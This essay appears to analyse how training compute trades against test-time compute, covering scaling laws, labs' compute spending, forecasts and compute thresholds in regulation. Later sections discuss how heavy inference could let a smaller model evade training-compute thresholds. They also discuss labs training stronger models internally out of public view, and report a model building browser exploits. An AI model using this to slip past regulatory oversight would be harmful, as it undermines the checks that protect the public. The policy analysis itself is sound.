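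The rule holds only within the straight section. In Hex, this section covers about two orders of magnitude of training compute, which under the rule is enough for a 23,000-fold range in the number of problems. Beyond the upper end, extra training no longer reduces the compute per problem, so solving more problems adds only test-time compute. With ten times as many problems as the section can accommodate, training's share of total compute falls from 54% to 11%.

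Developers also have to choose a model before they know how much people will use it. At the Hex rate, a developer who gets ten times as many problems as expected uses 78% more compute than the best model for that demand would have needed, and one who gets a tenth as many problems uses 69% more. Misjudging demand is a serious risk for companies that commit to buying compute years in advance. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) warns that Anthropic's cloud commitments could squeeze its margins if demand slows, since its customers can leave at any time.

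Finally, a FLOP may not cost the same in training and in use. A developer pays for training first and for use over the following months or years, when compute is usually cheaper. If a FLOP in use costs half as much on average, the best split at the Hex rate still puts 54% of spending into training, but only 37% of the FLOP. Low hardware utilization in use has the opposite effect, because it makes each FLOP more expensive.

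### Adding the cost of use to the Chinchilla rule

The budget rule sets how much compute to spend on training but not what size of model to train. DeepMind's Chinchilla rule, the source of the 20-tokens-per-parameter rule of thumb, sets the model size but accounts only for training compute. It gives the number of parameters N and training tokens D that minimize loss for a fixed training budget of 6ND. As the budget grows, N and D should increase at about the same rate.

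In 2024, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, turned the problem around. They fixed the loss and looked for the N and D that minimise

6ND + 2N·D_use,

where D_use is the number of tokens the model will read and write over its lifetime.

A developer who expects little use should train a model close to the Chinchilla-optimal size. To match the quality of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model over 100 billion tokens of use, "Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal" recommends 6 billion parameters and 18% more data. Heavy use calls for a much smaller model trained on much more data. A developer who wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and expects 10 trillion tokens of use should train a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times the data, which cuts total compute by 28%. These figures imply that training compute rises from about 2.8 × 10²³ to 3.6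 × 10²³ FLOP, while compute in use falls from 6 × 10²³ to 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP. Training's share of the total therefore rises from 32% to 57%. By Epoch AI's formula, 57% is the best share at an exchange rate of 1.3, which matches the local rate of about 1.3 that the Chinchilla formula gives for overtraining at that point.

Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters to test whether small models keep improving with so much data. The smallest model was still improving at 10,000 tokens per parameter, 500 times the rule of thumb. But a formula fitted only to runs with ordinary amounts of data overestimated the value of the extra tokens. Heavy overtraining therefore takes more compute than the Chinchilla formula predicts, and the best model is probably somewhat larger than the one the formula gives.

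The model that needs the least compute can differ from the one that costs the least. Sardana and colleagues assume that chips reach 50% of their maximum speed in training but only 1% when generating text. For 2 trillion tokens of use, a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model needs 1.3% more FLOP than the equally good model that needs the fewest, but it costs 36% more than the cheapest equally good model. A busy server that processes many requests together would reach more than 1% of maximum speed, so the cost gap should be smaller there.

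### The Train-to-Test laws

The 2024 law assumes that the model answers each request once. It allows for the cost of use, but not for the possibility that a small model could make up for its weakness with more attempts. Roberts and colleagues included this in their Train-to-Test scaling laws, published in April 2026. They add a term for the number of samples k:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ.

L is now the average of −log(pass@k) over a task's questions, and E, A, B, G and the exponents are constants fitted to experiments. The developer has one budget for training compute, 6ND, and another for the compute per token across all k samples, 2Nk. If the second budget is 140 billion FLOP per token, a 70-billion-parameter model can generate one sample, a 7-billion-parameter model ten, and a 1-billion-parameter model seventy.

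A larger model leaves room for both less data and fewer samples. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the best size:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β + γG/k^γ.

Without the last term, this is the condition behind the Chinchilla rule. The last term increases the right-hand side, so the parameter term on the left must increase too, which requires a smaller N. The saved training compute goes into more data.

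Roberts and colleagues fitted this formula, and a second one that predicts accuracy directly, to 106 checkpoints with 5 million to 901 million parameters, trained on about 50 million to 120 billion tokens. The eight tasks were simple enough for models of that size. Four came from existing tests, such as guessing the last word of a passage or answering elementary science questions. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the other four, each a set of 1,000 short questions, on facts, arithmetic, everyday causes and positions in space. Both formulas lead to much smaller models than the Chinchilla rule does, trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

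To check the formulas, they fitted them to 85 existing checkpoints, most of them trained on ordinary amounts of data, and predicted the results of 21 overtrained models they had trained themselves. Both formulas were slightly too optimistic, with an average error of 2.8% for the loss formula and 8.4% for the accuracy formula.

They also compared the best of the new models with the best Chinchilla-style model, giving both 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for training and 2 billion FLOP per token at test time. The small models did better on all eight tasks. The table shows four of them, with the number of samples each budget allows.

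| Task | Best overtrained model | Best Chinchilla-style model |
|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 49.9% (37 million parameters, 27 samples) | 27.3% (455 million, 2 samples) |
| Arithmetic | 57.9% (37 million, 27 samples) | 18.4% (901 million, 1 sample) |
| Simple facts | 14.6% (84 million, 12 samples) | 5.8% (901 million, 1 sample) |
| Elementary science (ARC-Easy) | 0.14% (149 million, 7 samples) | 0.07% (611 million, 2 samples) |

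The comparison may exaggerate the advantage. With that training budget, a 901-million-parameter model is trained on only about 5 tokens per parameter, so it is larger than the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter would suggest. Its size also limits it to a single attempt. The 455-million-parameter model is close to the rule of thumb, and it lost by a smaller ratio. Both models almost always failed the science questions, so that result has little practical meaning.

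The advantage remained after fine-tuning on the three tasks that had suitable training sets. After fine-tuning on the answers alone, an 84-million-parameter model scored 66.8% on science exam questions with a supporting passage, compared with 57.6% for the best Chinchilla-style model. Fine-tuning slightly reduced the recommended amount of overtraining, which is consistent with earlier evidence that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune.

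### What the joint law implies for the rate

The Train-to-Test formula can be turned into an exchange rate, although Roberts and colleagues do not do this. If the developer always picks the best model size, small changes in N make no difference to the loss, and the rate is

r = (βB/D^β) / (γG/k^γ).

This is a sum of errors like the ones in the section on theory, so the rate can't stay constant along an iso-performance curve. If γ were 0.3, taking ten times as many samples would halve the denominator and raise a rate of 1 to 2, even with the same amount of data. The best share of compute for training would then rise from 50% to 67%. A developer could still use Epoch AI's rule, but would have to recalculate r for each split.

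The additive formula also implies a limit that repeated sampling doesn't have. As k grows, the last term disappears and the loss approaches E + A/N^α + B/D^β, so beyond some point a weak model could never match a strong one. But if a model has some chance of success on every question, its pass@k approaches 100% and its true loss approaches zero. The additive formula may be accurate for the numbers of samples in the experiments, but it is poor evidence for where the span ends. The accuracy formula has no such limit, because its predicted pass@k keeps rising towards 100%.

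The results also cover a narrow case. All the models have fewer than a billion parameters, and the forecasts extend to 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, about 400,000 times that of the largest run. Pass@k also assumes a perfect verifier and ignores the verifier's compute. With an imperfect verifier, the best model would be larger than the laws indicate. The laws also don't cover long chains of thought, which helped Qwen3's smallest model on hard mathematics much less than they helped larger models.

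### What developers do

Developers have been moving in the direction these laws recommend since well before the laws appeared. Meta trained the first 7-billion-parameter Llama model on 1 trillion tokens in 2023, its successor on 2 trillion, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion, or almost 1,900 tokens per parameter. Across a larger set of models, Ruiloba Portilla estimates that model size relative to the Chinchilla recommendation falls by 42% a year, halving about every 15 months. Part of that decline may come from the spread of mixture-of-experts models, because the estimate counts only their active parameters.

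The trend shows that developers want models that take little compute to use, but not that they are planning for repeated sampling. A smaller model also responds faster, runs on cheaper hardware and generates training data for other models with less compute. It isn't clear how far developers can shrink a model. One estimate puts the smallest workable size at about 30% of the Chinchilla recommendation. Sardana and colleagues found no such limit, but they judged models mainly by average loss, which could easily stay low even if a model failed at rare, complex tasks. Ruiloba Portilla cites research in which models below a certain size never learned such tasks, however much data they had, because common tasks took up their capacity.

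Spending is harder to compare with the theory. Epoch AI's original argument began with a rough match at OpenAI, which was generating about 36 trillion tokens a year. A typical large model then trained on around 10 trillion tokens, each of which takes three times as much compute as a token in use, so the two totals were about equal. Epoch AI has since collected figures for three other companies:

| Company and period | R&D compute | Compute for serving customers | R&D share |
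|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The Chinese companies' figures come from their stock market listing documents, while Anthropic's are estimates from press reports. Anthropic's later filing for its own listing points to a larger R&D share. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, with an estimated less than a third spent on serving customers.

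Anthropic's 60% for 2025 is close to the 59% that a rate of 1.45 implies, but the 60% covers all R&D, including experiments, failed runs and work on future models. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs account for 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. If those percentages also apply to the periods in the table, counting only final runs lowers MiniMax's training share from 79% to about 46% and Z.ai's from 95% to about 71%. Applying OpenAI's percentage to Anthropic would give a training share of only 13%.

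Which figure to use depends on whether the company's experiments scale with its final training run. If a larger final run needs proportionally more experiments, the budget rule applies to the final run and the experiments together. If the company would run the same experiments regardless of its final model's size, they are a fixed cost and don't belong in the comparison. Timing also distorts the shares, because a fast-growing company pays this year for models that will earn most of their revenue later. That probably explains much of Z.ai's 95%, which would otherwise imply an exchange rate of about 20.

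## What do exchange rates imply for forecasts and compute thresholds?

A developer uses the exchange rate to divide a budget. A forecaster can use it to express growth in test-time compute as growth in training compute. If training compute grows by a factor g in a year and test-time compute per task grows by a factor h, the two together are worth as much as multiplying training compute alone by

g × h^(1/r),

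where r is the exchange rate.

Li estimated for Epoch AI in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year (*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). If all of the new capacity went into more compute per task, it would be equivalent to multiplying training compute by about 3.7 at the Hex rate, or by 2.9 at the survey's rate of 1.45. Pretraining compute grew about five times a year between 2020 and 2024, according to Ord's essay for Forethought, so the extra capacity would be equivalent to eight to ten months of growth at that pace.

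Li's figure measures how much work the chips can do. Their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6 times, but chips can do more work at the same peak speed if they spend less time waiting for data. Li's figure is the right one to use here because, for a fixed model, 4.6 times as many tokens take about 4.6 times as much arithmetic. Using 2.6 instead would lower the two results to 2.3 and 1.9.

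### Where new capacity goes

Very little of the new capacity may end up as extra compute per task, because people also want more tasks done. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. According to Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use has recently doubled about every month. A year at that pace would multiply it by about 4,000, so the pace can't last long, but even a few more months of it would exceed a 4.6-fold increase in capacity.

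Companies can also use new chips to run more agents side by side. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that two more years of chip production would be enough to run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the best current models, or billions using cheaper ones.

The table shows how the result depends on the number of tasks when total capacity grows 4.6 times.

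| Growth in number of tasks | Change in compute per task | Equivalent change in training compute, rate 1.18 | Equivalent change in training compute, rate 1.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 times | 3.7 times | 2.9 times |
| 2.1 times | 2.1 times | 1.9 times | 1.7 times |
| 4.6 times | None | None | None |
| 9.2 times | 0.5 times | 0.55 times | 0.62 times |

Uncertainty about how companies will use the capacity matters more here than uncertainty about the exchange rate. The budget rule also supports the lower rows, since under it, more problems call for a better-trained model and less compute per problem.

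Forecasters also risk counting test-time compute twice. Benchmark scores from the past two years already include the benefit of longer thinking, so extending the trend in these scores and then adding a bonus for new inference capacity counts some of that benefit again. The formula is safer for a forecast that starts from training compute alone.

### Paying on every use

Forecasters disagree about how much recent progress came from longer thinking, and about whether it matters. Ord, who attributes most of the early reasoning models' gains to longer answers, stresses that the cost of those answers recurs with every use. The first systems to match human experts at a job could then cost more than the experts, and might take years to affect the economy.

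Epoch AI replied that the cost of a fixed level of performance falls by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, which is equivalent to about fivefold a year. The savings come from shorter reasoning, better software, cheaper chips and smaller models that imitate larger ones. Epoch AI acknowledges that the decline may slow, since very small models may never become good agents. It also acknowledges that imitation tends to help more on benchmarks than in practice.

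Newer data make the decline look faster. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks and found that it fell by a factor of 13 per year. The cost fell fastest just after a model first reached a score, by a factor of 75 per year, and the decline slowed to a factor of 4.7 per year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, so some of the early decline may reflect shrinking profits.

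However, Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined 21,024 posted prices with benchmark scores and finds that the price per completed task has stopped falling. Adjusted for quality, the price of a token roughly halved each year, but reasoning models used so many more tokens that buyers saved nothing on each task. The findings most likely differ because Roodman and Bye follow only the cheapest model at each score, while Zhu's index covers the wider market. Buyers may therefore see little of the 13-fold decline unless they keep looking for the cheapest adequate model.

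Forecasts depend heavily on how fast the price per task falls. Suppose an AI system can do a job but costs 100 times as much as a person. It would match the person's cost in 1.8 years if the price fell 13-fold a year, in 2.9 years if it fell 5-fold a year, and never if it stayed flat.

### Larger tasks

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose argument Epoch AI cites in its reply, compares the cost of AI with the cost of human labour for the same work. An AI system can cost more to run because it uses more compute on a given task, or because it takes on a larger task that would also cost more for a person to do. Only the first makes AI less competitive with human labour.

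Suppose a model completes a two-hour task for $10, when a person would charge $200. If its successor completes a twenty-hour task for $100, when a person would charge $2,000, the model still costs 5% as much as the person, and the next model could repeat the step. If the twenty-hour task instead costs $1,000, the model costs half as much as the person, and another step like that would make it more expensive than the person.

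The distinction also matters for exchange rates, which compare systems at equal performance on the same tasks. At the Hex rate, a tenfold rise in tokens per task would be worth about seven times more training compute, but only if the tasks stayed the same. If the tasks became ten times longer, they may just require the extra tokens, and converting those tokens into training compute would count progress that didn't happen.

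METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures their time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon on METR's mostly software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours.

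In an essay on the cost of agents, Ord asks whether costs are growing faster than time horizons. If both triple each year, agents still cost the same multiple of human labour. With horizons growing tenfold, the cost of a task at the horizon could also rise tenfold without making agents less competitive. The pace of horizon growth therefore supports Greenblatt's reading, but settling the question would require matching cost figures.

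METR (2026) proposes getting those figures by plotting the score that an agent or a person achieves against the amount spent, usually in dollars. The agent's curve typically flattens sooner, so people have an advantage when the budget is large enough. According to The Decoder, METR uses the term "expenditure horizon" for the point where agents become more expensive than people. If that point moves towards larger budgets, progress is coming from more than increased spending.

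The recent acceleration in AI capabilities is hard to credit to longer thinking alone because, as Epoch AI notes, developers began using reasoning tokens, more test-time compute and more reinforcement learning within the same few months. Progress sped up around that time on three of Epoch AI's measures, but not on a fourth, which is based on a coding benchmark that allows five attempts and no outside tools. That is what one would expect if the extra progress depended on large test-time budgets, but Epoch AI also suggests that developers may have done little reinforcement learning for such tasks.

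### Why rates go out of date

An exchange rate reflects the training and inference methods in use when it was measured. Evidence from November 2026 suggests that pretraining has changed quickly since most of the rates were measured. OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models released since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next token used to rise by 2% a year and now rises by 17% a year.

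The most direct interpretation is that each FLOP of training improves performance more than it used to. The effect on the exchange rate depends on the kind of improvement. If a better method makes every training run as good as one with three times the compute, each iso-performance curve shifts sideways without changing slope. An exchange rate of 1.18, for example, would stay the same, but a model with the same training compute would need 3.6 times less test-time compute to reach the same performance. If the method instead makes each tenfold increase in training compute improve performance by 50% more, the rate rises from 1.18 to 1.77. The 4.6-fold growth in inference capacity would then be equivalent to only a 2.4-fold increase in training compute.

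OpenAI's chart plots loss against release date, so it can't distinguish these cases or even show that efficiency improved. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research and a stock of unused compute at once. If so, part of the drop in loss comes from using more FLOP, and loss should fall more slowly once that backlog runs out. This explanation seems at least as plausible as a lasting change in the return on training.

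According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR estimates the acceleration at 4 to 10 times, depending on how it fits the trend, but neither its own capability index nor Epoch AI's changed pace at the same time. Three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, and that using them better can raise benchmark scores while pretraining loss hardly moves. If so, the returns to training and to thinking have been changing at different times, and the ratio between them could have moved in either direction.

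There is little direct evidence on whether the exchange rate is changing. Ruiloba Portilla compared models released in successive half-years and found that newer ones score higher with the same number of tokens, while the gain from additional tokens shows no consistent trend. There were too few public results to repeat the exchange rate estimate for each period. Anyone who uses a rate from 2021 or 2023 to forecast several years ahead is therefore assuming that it has stayed the same.

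### What a training threshold can miss

Regulators use training compute to identify the models most likely to be dangerous. The EU AI Act places additional requirements on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP along with a company revenue test. A proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²² FLOP.

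These rules treat training compute as a proxy for capability, which works less well if users can make up for less training with more test-time compute. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that performs like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP when it uses 10,000 times more inference compute. That implies an exchange rate of 1.33. The table shows how much extra test-time compute the 10²⁴ FLOP model would need at other rates to match models at the two legal thresholds, if the iso-performance curve stays straight that far.

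| Exchange rate | To match 10²⁵ FLOP of training | To match 10²⁶ FLOP of training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 4.6 times | 21 times |
| 1.18 | 15 times | 225 times |
| 1.45 | 28 times | 800 times |
| 2 | 100 times | 10,000 times |

A low exchange rate makes it easier for developers to save on training, which is a problem for regulators who rely on a training threshold. The first row shows one possible value for the science-test estimate after converting tokens to FLOP, so the usual figures of 1.2 to 1.5 may make thresholds look safer than they are.

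The total compute needed for such large increases depends on the number of problems. If a model normally uses 10¹⁴ FLOP per problem, a 10,000-fold increase raises that to 10¹⁸. A thousand problems would then take 10²¹ FLOP, a thousandth of the model's training compute, while a billion would take 10²⁷, a thousand times the training compute. A threshold is therefore most likely to miss someone who wants very good answers to a few questions. Ord gives the example of information about chemical or biological weapons.

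Hacking is another, because an attacker can check an exploit by running it and needs only one that works. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in a controlled test, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 used security patches that had not yet reached users to build working exploits for six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each.

Ord applies the same reasoning to stolen and open-weight models. If good performance requires a lot of inference, a thief who takes a model's weights still has to pay for the chips to run it. Theft is then less valuable to anyone who wants to use the model widely, though it may be just as valuable to someone with a few harmful tasks. Training usually has to happen in one large data centre but inference doesn't, so governments will find inference harder to monitor by watching the largest sites. On the other hand, if the first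 human-level systems are too expensive for wide use, safety researchers and policymakers may have time to study them before they transform the economy.

### Whether the gains level off

In the February 2025 version of this argument, Ord described heavy inference as "breaking" the strategy of compute thresholds. In the October version, he says it only complicates the strategy, partly because many techniques stop helping after a few orders of magnitude and highly trained models benefit from inference too.

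Ruiloba Portilla tested the argument in August 2026 with public benchmark results and concluded that inference makes thresholds less effective but still useful. In every release period, scores levelled off as models used more tokens. Models with more training compute also scored higher at every token budget, so the best performance required both more training compute and more tokens. If a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP stops improving after a hundredfold increase in tokens, the 10,000-fold increase in Ord's example would add nothing further.

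These results are reassuring about a model that writes one long answer, but less so about other uses. The data don't cover repeated sampling with a check on the answers, the technique that Villalobos and Atkinson estimated could span six orders of magnitude in test-time compute. They come mostly from science and mathematics tests, and from runs meant to compare models at ordinary settings. The number of tokens at which scores peak has also grown over time on most of the tests. In AISI's simulated network attack, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. So although the plateau limits what a smaller model can do today, a regulator can't assume that it will stay where it is.

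Whether this defeats a threshold depends on what the threshold is for. If regulators want to find the most capable current models, training compute still works fairly well, because models on both sides of the threshold can use more inference and the larger ones usually stay ahead. If regulators want to mark a fixed level of danger, as MIRI's proposal does, they have to account for the capability that the best inference methods can add. With a useful span of three orders of magnitude and a rate of 1.45, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to fall to about 10²³ to cover the same capabilities. Better training methods also require a lower threshold, since they let a developer reach a given capability with less compute.

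A developer can also use inference to train the next model, which Ord calls iterated distillation and amplification. Language models would be trained in the same loop as AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, in which a network learns to predict the results of its own search. Ord estimates that AlphaGo Zero went through about 1,160 rounds of this. The compute used for this counts towards the EU threshold, but the obligations apply only when a company places the model on the European market, so a company could use a much stronger model internally without the public knowing. Ruiloba Portilla considers this concern harder to dismiss than the first. Smaller models and falling prices make training data cheap to generate, but public data can't show whether companies are repeatedly training models this way.

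### Other places to draw the line

Ord considers adding a second, lower threshold for reasoning models, whose post-training lets them benefit from heavy inference. For example, a rule might cover every model above 10²⁶ FLOP of pretraining and every reasoning model above 10²⁴. This would catch more of the relevant models, but the boundary would be less clear. Adding each user's inference compute to the total would be harder still because, as Ord points out in the earlier essay for Forethought, it would mean regulating how people use models, while the current rules regulate dangerous objects.

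Another option is a limit on pretraining loss. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that each laboratory should stop at agreed limits, based on loss and other measurements, until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Unlike a FLOP threshold, a loss limit accounts for better pretraining methods. But Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning (RL). According to Techkoll, he observed that large-scale RL greatly improved capabilities while barely changing the loss. A loss limit would also miss gains from longer thinking, for the same reason that a limit on training FLOP does.

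Regulators could instead test directly for dangerous capabilities, with a large inference budget. According to Ord, SB 53 would not allow this, but the EU AI Act would, because it lets the AI Office designate models by their capabilities. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires developers to consider inference compute when they assess risks.

### Testing along a curve

A capability test needs its own rule for how much compute the model may use. Brown proposed in 2026 that developers report performance as a curve against test-time compute, because a single score does not show trends that matter for capability and safety. Brown also wants companies to account for realistic heavy use in their preparedness frameworks, the policies that tie safeguards to dangerous capabilities.

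AISI has tested models in this way, raising the token budget and recording the success rate, reliability, efficiency and hardest task completed at each level. If a model's results have levelled off by the largest budget tested, a larger budget will probably add little. If they are still improving, the final score is only a lower bound on what the model can do, and a developer who reports that the model stayed below a danger level has shown this only for that budget.

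Safety evaluations should base their largest budget on what a capable attacker could afford, which may be far more than an ordinary customer would pay. Evaluators should also provide the tools and checks that attacker would have, since a model that can test its own exploits will get more from a thousand attempts than one that can't. At 100 million tokens per attempt and a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, ten attempts at each of 50 tasks would cost $500,000. To limit the expense, developers could run the full budget on the few tasks most relevant to serious harm, and use smaller budgets elsewhere to see whether the curve of performance against budget is bending.

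The budget also has to allow for falling prices, but the right rate depends on whether the question is about one model or all models. Zhu finds that the posted price of the same model falls by only about 10% a year, while Roodman and Bye find that the lowest price of reaching a given score falls 13-fold a year. If a company discovers that its model can carry out an attack for $50,000, the same attack with that model will probably still cost about $45,000 after a year. At Roodman and Bye's average pace, some other model would be able to do it for about $4,000 by then.
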